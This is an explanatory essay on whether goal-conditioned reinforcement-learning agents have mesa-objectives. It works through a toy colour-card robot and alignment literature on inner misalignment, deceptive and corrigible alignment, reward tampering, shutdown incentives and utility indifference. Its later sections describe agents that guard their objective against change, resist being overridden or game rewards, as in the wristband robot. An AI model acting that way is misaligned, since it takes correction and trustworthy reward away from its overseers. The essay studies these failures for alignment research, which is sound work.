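# Does an agent that follows its goal input have a mesa-objective of its own?

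## What are a goal input and a mesa-objective?

A goal-conditioned agent is a trained system that acts on a view of its situation and a goal input, the part of its input reserved for specifying what it should achieve. The goal input can be a target position, an image or a line of text. A mesa-objective is a criterion inside a trained system that the system uses to choose among possible actions and that no programmer wrote down. The first term comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, the second from research on AI safety. A goal-conditioned agent seems to receive its objective from outside, a new one each time somebody uses it, whereas safety researchers worry about objectives that training has left inside the system. So it is not obvious whether an agent that follows its goal input has a mesa-objective, or what that objective would be.

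### One policy, many goals

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state $s$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy (in practice, the weights of a neural network) to increase the total reward. The simplest form of reinforcement learning has one reward function and hence one task. For example, an agent that plays only one video game needs no input specifying which game to win.

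Goal-conditioned training gives the policy a second argument, so it becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ when the goal is $g$. The reward also depends on $g$. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives each goal a test that a state passes or fails, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the state passes. In its robot-arm tasks, $g$ was a point in space, and a state passed if a box or puck lay within a small tolerance of that point. The goal stays fixed for an episode, which is one run of the task from start to end. Work on robot arms still uses this kind of reward; the one in *ACDC* (2026) is 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside.

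Training then looks for the policy with the best average. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the quantity to maximize as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_g,\; s_0 \sim \rho_0,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, g)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, g, a_t)\Big].$$

$J$ is the total reward the policy earns on average when the goal is drawn from $p_g$ and the starting state from $\rho_0$, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$. Because $J$ averages over goals, it scores the policy's whole mapping from situations and goals to actions, not its performance on any particular goal. A policy that does very well on one goal and very badly on the rest gets a low score.

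*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces goal inputs to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, whose system received extra input patterns encoding which task to carry out next; *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites Kaelbling's work of 1993. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function $V(s, g)$ to estimate future reward for any state $s$ and goal $g$, and showed that it could generalize to goals absent from training. In one experiment, they trained it on goals in three rooms of a maze, and it then guided the agent to goals in the fourth. Andrychowicz and colleagues added relabelling, in which the algorithm stores the actions from a failed attempt a second time under the goal they did reach, as if a hockey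 player who missed to the right had been aiming at a net further to the right.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) lists current uses that include navigation by coordinates, camera-guided robot manipulation and the automation of user interfaces. Schaul and colleagues explicitly set aside the "thorny" question of where the goals come from. In most of this work, the experimenter picks them.

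An agent can receive a goal input without needing it to succeed. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a grid world of coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, in which the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells and receives a written instruction such as "go to the red ball". In the GoToObj level, the room holds a single object, so the agent can succeed without understanding the instruction. GoToRedBall adds distracting objects, but the target is always a red ball, and *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that vision alone is still enough. In GoToLocal, the instruction can name objects of several colours and kinds, so the agent has to parse the text. Of these three levels, only GoToLocal trains a goal-conditioned agent in the full sense, meaning one whose actions depend on both the situation and the goal input.

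In a further simplified version of GoToLocal, a robot is in a room with a red, a blue and a green object, and holds a card that names one colour. At the start of each episode, the experimenter places the robot and the objects at random and draws a card, with each colour equally likely. The episode ends when the robot reaches an object. The reward $R(s, g)$ is 1 if that object has the colour $g$ named on the card and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, $J$ is the robot's success rate. A robot that ignores the card and always drives to the red object succeeds in a third of the episodes, while one that uses the card can succeed in all of them, so training should favour using the card.

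The robot has a blue card but reaches the green object by accident, so it earns no reward. The algorithm then relabels the attempt by replaying it with a green card, and the attempt now counts as a success. In this kind of training, whether reaching the green object earns a reward depends on the card.

### Optimizing, and having been optimized

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-objective". The paper first distinguishes what someone optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization. The designer did the optimizing by searching through possible caps.

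*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer narrowly. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs internally, so getting good results is not enough.

Machine learning always involves at least one optimizer in this sense, the learning algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select among possible systems the base objective. For the card robot, the base objective is the success rate averaged over cards and rooms. Sometimes the network that the base optimizer finds also runs a search. For example, it might predict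 the outcomes of various plans and pick the plan with the best predicted outcome. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of above), and the criterion it uses to choose among its possible outputs is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a small agent inside it.

None of this requires rewards, either. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still teaches the 2019 vocabulary, notes that a mesa-optimizer could arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word.

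Programmers choose the base objective but have no such direct hold on the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues put the relation into two lines, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own criterion:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

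The base optimizer picks the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ does best on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the other expression, where it produces the policy. At no point does the base optimizer compare the two objectives with each other; it sees behaviour on the training data, and any $O_{\text{mesa}}$ that yields the same behaviour there earns the same score. (The notation also has no separate place for a goal input. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ depends on the policy and the weights, which is natural enough for an agent with one task, and less so for a robot with a card.)

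### A trained model may have no mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly say that there need not always be a mesa-objective, since the algorithm that training finds will not always perform optimization. For example, suppose the card robot's room is a grid of six by six cells, with the robot and the three objects in different cells. There are 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 arrangements, and with three possible cards, about 4.2 million combinations. A table listing the correct next move for each combination would take the robot to the right object every time, but would contain no search and no objective. A much shorter rule would also work: turn until the patch of colour matching the card is in the middle of the camera image, then drive forward, steering around anything in the way. A third robot might simulate several routes, check which of them end at the object of the card's colour,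 and take the shortest of those. All three robots could have a perfect record, but only the one that simulates routes is a mesa-optimizer.

The three robots share a behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the output of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function that would explain a system's behaviour. They took the idea from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* about the reward function that an agent "*seems* to be optimizing". For each robot, the natural inference is "reach the object whose colour is on the card". Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only that of behaving like a bottle cap, so we can't tell what goes on inside a system from the fact that it has one.

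This makes mesa-optimizers hard to identify. The 2019 paper acknowledges that optimizers have no general, precise definition, and that it is hard to check whether a given model is one because researchers have limited ability to interpret neural networks' internals. In a footnote, it also assumes that search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but acknowledges that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Saying that a trained agent has a mesa-objective is therefore a claim about its internals that its success rate cannot establish.

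Hubinger and colleagues do give a reason to expect search in some cases, in the form of a toy model. Suppose that training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend on $N$ task instances, each of which needs an entirely different policy. Spending $f(x)$ of these bits yields a network able to do $x$ bits of search when it runs. The remainder, $P - f(x)$, has to cover all the instances, while the search goes entirely into whichever instance is at hand. Each instance therefore gets

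$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of search is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training, where $N$ is the number of instances. If it takes 50, it is worth adding with a hundred instances but not with twenty. Variety therefore favours search, and a goal input adds variety because every starting situation now comes with several goals.

However, it is doubtful how far this applies to a goal-conditioned agent. The paper describes its model's simplifications as questionable, and the card robot does not satisfy the main one. Driving to a red object and driving to a blue one take nearly the same policy, so the short steering rule covers both. An agent with thousands of goals that need different chains of steps would fit the model better.

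### Red doors

When a trained model does have a mesa-objective, that objective can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing during training. The standard example, from Hubinger and colleagues, is an agent that learns to get through mazes. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour. The agent then faces a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it reliably navigates to the blue door, it is robustly aligned, which for a mesa-optimizer means that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across situations, including ones outside training. If it reliably navigates to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, which means that its mesa-objective matched the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. If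 it just gets lost, that is a failure of skill. The pseudo-aligned agent is the worrying one because it is still good at mazes and uses that skill to reach the wrong thing.

Inner alignment is the problem of closing this gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers wanted. They describe deceptive alignment as an extreme case of inner misalignment, in which a model behaves as if it were aligned while its mesa-objective differs from the base objective.

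Unlike the card robot, the maze agent has no goal input. Whether it pursues doors or red things, its objective is in its weights, and nothing it is shown at the start of an episode is meant to change that objective.

### Three questions about the card robot

Suppose training has produced the version of the robot that simulates routes and ranks them. When the card is red, it ranks routes to the red object highest, and when the card is blue, it ranks routes to the blue object highest. The robot may have a single mesa-objective, "reach whatever colour the card names", which training fixed in its weights and which stays the same for every card. This is called a pointer objective. Alternatively, the card may supply the objective, so that the robot has a different one in each episode and none of its own.

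The robot may also have goals that the card did not name. For example, it might head for the red object when the card is blank or names a colour that is missing from the room. A perfect training record would not rule this out, because training included no such episodes.

Does the argument for inner misalignment require the robot to have a goal in its weights that it pursues whatever goal is on its card, or could a robot that only follows its card already be misaligned?

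## Is "do what the goal input says" itself an objective?

The card robot that simulates routes ranks their outcomes, and its ranking depends on the card. Let $S(g, o)$ be the score it gives outcome $o$ when the card names colour $g$. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the robot ends at the object of colour $g$ and 0 if it ends at a different one. (A small deduction for each step would make it choose short routes.) Training put this rule into the weights, and the rule stays the same in every episode. It is a two-place score, since it takes both a card and an outcome, and all its values fit into a small table.

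| Card | Robot reaches red | Robot reaches blue | Robot reaches green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now fill in "red" for the card and leave the outcome open. This gives $S_{\text{red}}(o) = S(\text{red}, o)$, which is the top row of the table. It is a one-place score: it ranks outcomes and doesn't mention cards. Filling in the card changes none of the numbers, so it can't change the robot's choice either. If $o(a)$ is the outcome of taking route $a$, then

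$$\arg\max_a S(\text{red}, o(a)) = \arg\max_a S_{\text{red}}(o(a)).$$

Suppose the green object is two steps away, the red one five and the blue one seven, and the card is red. One observer thinks the robot has a pointer objective and predicts that it will pass the green object and go on to the red one. Another thinks its objective today is simply "reach red", and she makes the same prediction. The two observers will agree about every room and every card, as long as the card stays the same throughout the episode. (They can disagree once somebody, perhaps the robot, can change it.)

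Both the two-place and the one-place score are criteria for choosing among routes, so either fits the definition of a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-objective is "determined entirely by [the mesa-optimizer's] internal workings". This favours the pointer objective, because a card is not part of a robot's internal workings. But once the robot has read the card, the colour is inside the robot too, in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes from its input. So the remark settles the question only if "internal workings" means the weights alone. The question doesn't arise for an agent with one task, like the one in the maze with red doors.

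### An objective with a pointer in it

The case for calling the two-place score $S$ a mesa-objective is that training produced it, it stays constant from episode to episode, and no programmer wrote it. The programmers did write something very similar, the reward $R(s, g)$, which they used to score episodes. Training arrived at $S$ because robots with $S$ do well on $R$, but nothing guarantees that the two are the same.

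For example, suppose the reward depends on the paint colour that the experimenter recorded for each object, while the robot's score depends on the colour in its camera image. Under the white lamps used in training, the two always match. Under a blue lamp, the green object may look blue, and a robot with a blue card may drive to it. The fault is in the rule that connects the word on the card to things in the room, not in the card or the robot's driving. Someone who attributes the two-place score to the robot can describe this fault once, while someone who attributes only one-place goals to it has to describe the fault separately for each card.

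Hubinger and colleagues come closest to describing a pointer objective in their 2019 paper when they ask how a mesa-optimizer could end up doing well on the base objective after very long training. The base optimizer can build information about the base objective into the mesa-objective until the two match, which they call internalization. The resulting system is internally aligned. Alternatively, the system can learn about the base objective from its input while it runs, and store that information with its other knowledge about the world. A deceptively aligned system uses this knowledge to do well in training for the sake of some other objective. A corrigibly aligned system has a mesa-objective that "points to" the knowledge, so it pursues whatever it learns the base objective to be.

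A pointer objective has the same structure, but the card robot's pointer leads instead to the card, which contains only a small part of the task. The word "red" doesn't specify whether the robot should touch the object or photograph it, or whether reaching it earns a reward or a penalty. The robot gets all of that from its weights.

Suppose the experimenters reverse the scoring, so that the robot earns a reward for reaching any object except the one whose colour is on the card, and they post the new rule on the wall. A corrigibly aligned robot that could read the notice would start avoiding the named colour, whereas a robot with the fixed score $S$ would keep driving to objects of that colour. In the vocabulary of the 2019 paper, a card robot whose $S$ agrees with $R$ in all situations is internally aligned, because it has internalized its base objective, which leaves the colour to be set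 by the card.

The 2019 paper treated corrigible alignment mostly as a kind of robust alignment. In a follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, Hubinger describes it as very unstable, because it requires "you to get your pointer just right", and therefore divides it in two. The alignment is corrigible robust alignment if the pointer is robust, and corrigible pseudo-alignment if the pointer leads to a proxy that correlated with the base objective in training but can diverge from it later. The robot under the blue lamp has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its pointer leads from the word "blue" to whatever looks blue, which in training was always the right object.

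A commenter on the follow-up post found the phrase "point to" too vague. The commenter imagined a model of 10 billion bits that would pursue a very different objective, just as capably, if a certain 100 of them were flipped, and asked whether such a model could be the result of internalization or must be pointing to something. Those 100 bits store the objective compactly, much as the card stores the colour. But the bits are part of the trained model and don't change when it runs on a new input, whereas the experimenter draws a new card for every episode. So compactness can't be what makes something a pointer. A better criterion is whether the information arrives while the system runs. By that criterion, the card robot has a pointer for the colour and for nothing else.

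### Can the two objectives agree?

Strictly speaking, a mesa-objective can neither agree nor disagree with a base objective, and the same is true of $S$ and $R$, because the two functions have different domains. The base objective scores whole policies, in the robot's case by success rate. A mesa-objective scores the options that one system is considering, such as routes. They can't agree, just as a ranking of restaurants can't agree with a ranking of dishes. Without some other way to relate them, robust alignment would be impossible, or at least undefined, and it would be misleading to speak of a "gap" between the objectives that better training might close.

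The usual way of evaluating a model in training suggests a repair. Suppose that each task instance $x$ comes with its own score $u_x$ for outputs, and that the base objective is the average of these scores:

$$O_{\text{base}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[u_x(m(x))\big].$$

Here, $m(x)$ is the output of system $m$ on instance $x$. If the mesa-objective can also depend on the instance, and the system's internal options can be translated into outputs, then both objectives score the same outputs for each $x$. We can then measure the difference between the scores and average it over instances. But some base objectives aren't averages of per-instance scores (one that rewards a robot for varying its routes from day to day, for example), and the translation from internal options to outputs may be hard to find in a real network.

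For a goal-conditioned agent, the quantity $J$ that training maximizes is already such an average, where an instance is a room plus a card and $u_x$ is the reward with the card filled in. We can then compare the objectives by comparing the robot's table with the experimenter's. They match if each row ranks the outcomes in the same order in both tables, even if the numbers differ. For example, the robot would make the same choices if its table had 10 wherever the experimenter's had 1.

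The repaired mesa-objective takes the input as an argument, as the two-place score does. This is a good reason to use the two-place score to check whether the robot is aligned on all its cards, because "reach red" can only be compared with the red row. But it doesn't establish that the robot has one objective rather than three, since three separate rows contain the same nine numbers as the table.

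### Shah's question and Wentworth's answer

The opposite view, that the card supplies the objective and the robot has none of its own, comes up in an exchange between two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, in the comments on Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth assumed that a trained AI system would contain a retargetable search, a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it. He also assumed that the system would have an internal concept of whatever people wanted it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". Researchers with good enough tools for reading a network's internals could then find both and make that concept the search's goal. Wentworth thought this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though people would still have to choose the right target.

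Shah doubted that the systems that matter would work like this. He argued that searching is slower than using learned shortcuts, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A system might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would be coming up with them.

To find out what Wentworth meant, Shah described two designs. In the first, the system generates useful subgoals, writes each one as a problem for a search subroutine (Shah's example was A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths), and carries out the plan the subroutine returns. In the second, the whole system is a search. Its weights contain a model of the world and a single goal function, and for every input it looks for the plan that scores highest on that function.

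Wentworth said he meant roughly the design with the subroutine. He added that people work that way too, and gave the example of a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad by Christmas. Shah was surprised. He had been thinking of the other design all along because, as he understood the term, a system with a search subroutine wasn't a mesa-optimizer. He asked, "what would its mesa objective be?"

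The card robot's route search runs on "red" in one episode and on "blue" in another, and it would run equally well on any position in the room. Similarly, a car's navigation system doesn't have Leeds as its objective just because a driver typed "Leeds". It would also be odd to say that its objective is "wherever the driver types", since "it finds routes" describes everything it does.

Wentworth replied that the outermost search has a special status. A search can call itself to solve parts of its problem. For example, the robot's search for a route to the red object might start a second search for a way around the green one, which might start a third for a way out of a corner. Each search has a target, but Wentworth proposed setting only the target of the "outermost call", the search that the others serve. Shah accepted that a trained program could be structured this way and said that, if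 it were, he had no very strong reason to think the proposal would fail. But he still expected real systems to be much more specialized to the domains they trained on, with search playing a minor part.

Wentworth's answer separates the robot's goal from its instrumental goals, such as getting around the green object, which it pursues because they help it reach something else. But this doesn't settle whether the robot has an objective of its own. The target of the outermost call is "red" today because the card is red today, and the same question applies to the part of the robot that passes the colour from the card to the search. Shah had also pointed out that some part of the system must be deciding how to retarget the search as it goes along.

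In a person, that part presumably weighs one project against another. In the card robot, it could be just a wire that carries the colour from the card reader to the search, so that the robot never compares following the card with doing something else. If so, there is a reason to deny that "follow the card" is a mesa-objective. A mesa-objective is a criterion that a search uses, and this robot's searches use only "red", "blue" and "green".

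Training could also produce a robot whose search has the fixed target "I am at an object of the colour on the card" and treats the colour on the card as a fact about the world, like the position of a wall. For this robot, reading the card is a step in the plan. The two-place score is then the criterion of the outermost search, and Shah's question has an answer. The two robots would go to the same objects in every training episode, but this one has a mesa-objective that contains a pointer, while the other has a new mesa-objective for each card. So whether "do what the goal input says" is an objective would depend on the robot.

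Real networks may also not separate neatly into a search and a slot for its target. Another commenter on Wentworth's post brought up the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with very specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. If the goal were instead to get as many pawns as possible, the search could be kept, but the shortcuts would be useless. Wentworth thought that good shortcuts depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide for any start and end points. The card robot could use straight-line distance for all three colours. But it might also have learned that red objects are easy to spot from far away, and have a quick routine for red cards only. Its weights would then contain something specific to red that makes it faster on red cards but isn't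 a goal of reaching red.

### Goals that vary with the situation

Both answers so far assume that something in the robot is definite enough to be its objective, either permanently or for one episode. Critics of this assumption often speak of wrapper-minds. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022) used this term in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* for minds in which all the thinking serves one goal that the thinking can never revise. The same blogger had earlier asked on the forum LessWrong, in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, why anybody expected advanced AI to be like that. nostalgebraist conceded that a system that already has a fixed goal will resist changes to it, but argued that this doesn't explain how it came to have such a goal.

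If the card robot has a pointer objective, it has the structure of a wrapper-mind, because its rule "follow the card" is as closed to revision as any wrapper-mind's goal. But it lacks the particular fixed goal that makes wrapper-minds so alarming. The rule has almost no content until somebody writes a colour on the card, and anybody with a pen can change what the robot does next.

Quintin Pope, one of the people who answered the question, rejected the idea of a mesa-objective that a system pursues "at all times, regardless of the external situation". In his view, systems that learn to pursue goals have something closer to a continuous range of possible goals, and the situation determines which are active and how strongly. The whole distribution also shifts as the system encounters new situations. If the card robot is like this, the card is one of several influences on where it goes. Others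 could perhaps include a red object right in front of it, or the corner where red objects often stood in training. "Reach whatever colour the card names" would then describe the robot's behaviour in training fairly well but be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and there would be no further fact about which colour it was really pursuing.

In another answer, Rob Bensinger gives a reason to expect shifting goals to settle down. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice will try to cure the werewolf or chain her up once she can. The two might also agree to merge into one agent that pursues a compromise, since both would prefer that to endlessly undoing each other's work.

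Alice and the werewolf have reason to compete or merge because they have different goals and each has to live with what the other did. The red-card and blue-card robots also have different goals, but the experimenter resets the room after each episode, and the robot's goal on a red day is only about that day. It therefore has no reason to interfere with the blue-card robot. Bensinger's argument has little force for a goal-conditioned agent unless its goals reach beyond the episode.

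Thane Ruthenis's *in defense of wrapper minds* argued that training can push a system towards a unifying goal. Ruthenis accepted that learned rules of thumb are enough for many tasks, and often faster than working out what would score best. But if a system trains in so many different environments that the rules it needs don't fit into its memory, training would have to give it a way to generate new rules on the spot. Ruthenis argued that this generator would have to aim at the reward function $R$ itself, because any other target would differ from $R$ in at least one environment, and training would correct it there. Training would also gradually remove any other goals, since they use up effort that could go towards $R$.

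Ruthenis wasn't writing about goal inputs, but his argument applies to them. In goal-conditioned training, $R$ contains the goal as a variable, so a system that aims at $R$ in every environment aims at whatever goal it has received. This aim is a pointer objective. If Ruthenis is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of goals ends up with one permanent objective.

One commenter asked why the network should represent the reward function at all, when it could generate "win this game of Go" in one context and some other goal in the next, which might also take up less space. The network might learn, for instance, to move right whenever it detects a circle. This could be exactly what the reward favours, even though the reward plays no part in the network's decisions. Another commenter suggested that rules tied to particular contexts could call the generator in unfamiliar situations, store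 the new rules it produced, and carry on as before. The same commenter worried that the argument was circular, because whenever training produced a system that didn't aim at $R$, Ruthenis could reply that the environments hadn't been diverse enough.

Ruthenis asked what mechanism would generate these goals in each context, and which goals it would generate in environments unlike those in training. By the end of the discussion, he agreed that diverse training was one effect that pushes towards a unifying goal, and not the only one. He was also ambivalent about the generator's structure. His remaining claim is much weaker than the one he started with, and it doesn't apply to the card robot, whose three colours and single room are not nearly diverse enough to require a generator. His question is still useful because two systems that generate the same goals in familiar situations may generate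 different ones in unfamiliar situations, and we can test whether they do.

### The calculator objection

A pocket calculator shows 12 when somebody types 7 + 5, and 16 when somebody types 7 + 9. Its rule is fixed, and the input determines what it does with the rule. If following a goal input is itself an objective, then the calculator seems to have one too, namely to answer whatever people type into it. That conclusion comes from using the word "objective" very broadly, since we have learned nothing new about calculators. Ruthenis used an arithmetic calculator as his example of something that does its job without pursuing anything much.

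The same move works for any device whatsoever. Let $f$ be the function that takes its inputs to its outputs, and define

$$S_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The device always gets the highest possible score on $S_f$. The same was true of the bottle cap and its behavioural objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call it "neither interesting nor useful to know" that a system optimizes such an objective. Adding an input to the objective doesn't make it less trivial. The card robot that looks up its moves in a table also maximizes its own $S_f$, and someone who has the table learns nothing more about the robot by being told that it wants to follow its card.

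"Reach the colour on the card" is far shorter than the table and gets 4.2 million moves right, so it describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour. That doesn't show that the agent has an objective of its own, because "show the sum" is also far shorter than a list of every sum a calculator can do.

A better reply is that $S_f$ scores outputs and $S(g, o)$ scores outcomes, and a system can often bring about the same outcome in several ways. When a segment of the calculator's display burns out, the calculator keeps sending the same signals and the answer appears wrong, because it has no process for finding another way to show 12. Suppose the experimenter puts a long wall between the robot and the red object, after training without walls. A robot that ranks routes by where they end should go around the wall, using a series of moves it has never made, as long as its simulation can represent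 walls. The robot with the table has no entry for such a room. The robot with the short steering rule will get past a small obstacle but not past a wall that hides the object from its camera. So the claim that a robot is pursuing the red object adds information to a table of its inputs and outputs. The claim is true of the robot that ranks routes, false of the robot with the table, and partly true of the robot with the steering rule.

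The wall shows only that a robot has a goal in an episode with a red card. Calling "do what the card says" an objective is a stronger claim, because it implies that the robot uses the same rule for every card. This claim can also be tested. If the robot with a blue card goes to the wrong object because it matches colours by how they look in the camera image, it should make the same kind of mistake with a green card under a suitable lamp. If further training on red cards alone teaches it to stop a little short of the object, it should tend to stop short on blue cards as well. If it is given a card that says "orange", a colour it can recognize but has never had on a card, it should go to the orange object. A robot with three separate goals and a switch between them could have the same perfect training record, but its mistakes with one card need not carry over to the others, and it would have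 no goal for the switch to select when given an orange card.

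## Does such an agent want to change, protect or better understand its goal input?

The card robot's two observers could disagree about its objective and still predict the same behaviour, because the card didn't change during the episode. Now suppose the card is red and the robot finds a switch that turns it blue. Using the switch carries no penalty, and afterwards the robot heads for the object that matches the card's colour. It reaches the red object with probability 0.5 when it tries, and the blue one with probability 0.9. If it fails, it reaches neither object. Whether the robot uses the switch depends on how its objective relates to the card.

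Agent A wants to reach the red object. If it turns the card blue, it will later drive to the blue object and never reach the red one, so it leaves the switch alone. Suppose somebody else will turn the card blue with probability 0.4. This lowers A's chance of reaching red from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If A can prevent the change, for example by guarding the card, it will do so even if that lowers its chance of success by up to 0.2.

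Agent B wants the robot to reach whatever colour the card finally shows. It uses the switch because 0.9 is better than 0.5, and would still use it if doing so carried a penalty of almost 0.4. It doesn't object if someone else turns the card blue. But if blue were the harder colour, B would protect its red card just as A does.

Agent C plans as though the current card will always guide it. When it considers the switch, it imagines driving to the red object either way, so it values both options at 0.5. If using the switch takes even a single step, C won't use it. C also sees no benefit in guarding the card. If somebody turns the card blue, C drives to the blue object, having done nothing to cause or prevent the change.

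B has a pointer objective that refers to what the card says at the end. A pointer to what the card said at the start would produce A's behaviour, so we also have to specify which time the pointer refers to. A could also be a robot that took "reach red" from the card and kept it as its objective. C resembles the robot with a wire from its card reader to its route search, as long as its simulation of the future leaves out the wire.

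### Tampering with the objective

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed very similar agents. They were concerned with the reward function that a computer actually runs, which can change while the agent is acting. Let $\Theta_t$ be the setting of this function at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state. At time $k$, an agent could maximize either of these sums:

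$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The sum on the left scores each future state by the setting in force at that time. An agent that maximizes it may gain by changing the setting, as B does. The sum on the right scores every future state by today's setting, which removes that motive. But the agent's later actions will still follow the later settings. An agent that accounts for this when planning may try to preserve today's setting, like A. One that doesn't has no reason to influence the setting, like C.

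In the paper's running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1 by stepping on certain other squares. The best policy for an agent like B is to set both rewards to +1 and collect both. An agent like A avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent like C doesn't avoid the user or change the rewards itself, and ends up gathering diamonds.

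Sticking to its first objective makes A harmful here because that objective was a mistake. The same behavior would be useful if an accident, such as a gust of wind, turned the card over. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice between A and C open, saying it depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

C's indifference also requires that the reward setting affects nothing except the agent's own rewards. Suppose a second robot reads the same card and clears a path to the object named on it. Then even C has a reason to keep the card red, since it expects to go on driving to the red object and needs the help.

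These results describe what would be optimal for agents with particular objectives. Everitt and colleagues say that they deal only with outer alignment, so their analysis doesn't show which of these agents a trained network would resemble.

The case for expecting agents like A is old. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent maximizing some utility function usually achieves more of it by continuing to maximize it in future. The agent therefore has a reason to resist changes, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent. If an agent regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overridden, it prefers a lower chance of being overridden, other things being equal. This can hold even for an agent whose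 goal is to promote human welfare, which wouldn't kill the people who could override it but might still try to prevent them from doing so.

One objection is that this doesn't tell us how strong the incentive is. The philosopher Gallow, whom Clark discusses, argues that arbitrarily chosen desires only bias an agent towards such behaviour. Clark replies that the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on how likely different goals are, but concedes that direction without magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For agent A, the magnitude is 0.2, so A will let somebody turn the card if guarding it means losing 0.25.

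### Paying the robot to be indifferent

Could we remove B's wish to bring about a new card but keep its willingness to accept one? Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes what a solution would look like. A switch changes the AI from optimizing one utility function to optimizing another. The AI should want the switch to keep working, but it should not want to press it or to stop other people from pressing it.

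Soares and colleagues studied this with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design gives the agent one utility function if the button isn't pressed and another that rewards shutting down if it is. This has the same structure as agent B. If shutting down provides too little utility, the agent will use resources to prevent the press. If it provides too much, the agent will use resources to cause the press, and might even do harm to get the programmers to press the button.

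Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give a more everyday example in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. At a concert, a robot is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and it later works at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for a mistaken wristband if a human checks, which happens one time in a hundred. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because it can expect 0.99 per guest that way and only about 0.5 if it gives them just to people who look adult.

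The remedy in both papers is a correction to the reward. For the card robot, it is an amount added whenever the card turns blue, after the robot has taken some action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{red}} \mid \text{card stays red};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{blue}} \mid \text{card turns blue};\, a].$$

In the original example this adjustment is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. A blue card is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, the same as a red one, so the robot won't give up anything to change or protect the card. Once the card is blue, the adjustment stays the same whatever the robot does next, so it still drives to the blue object.

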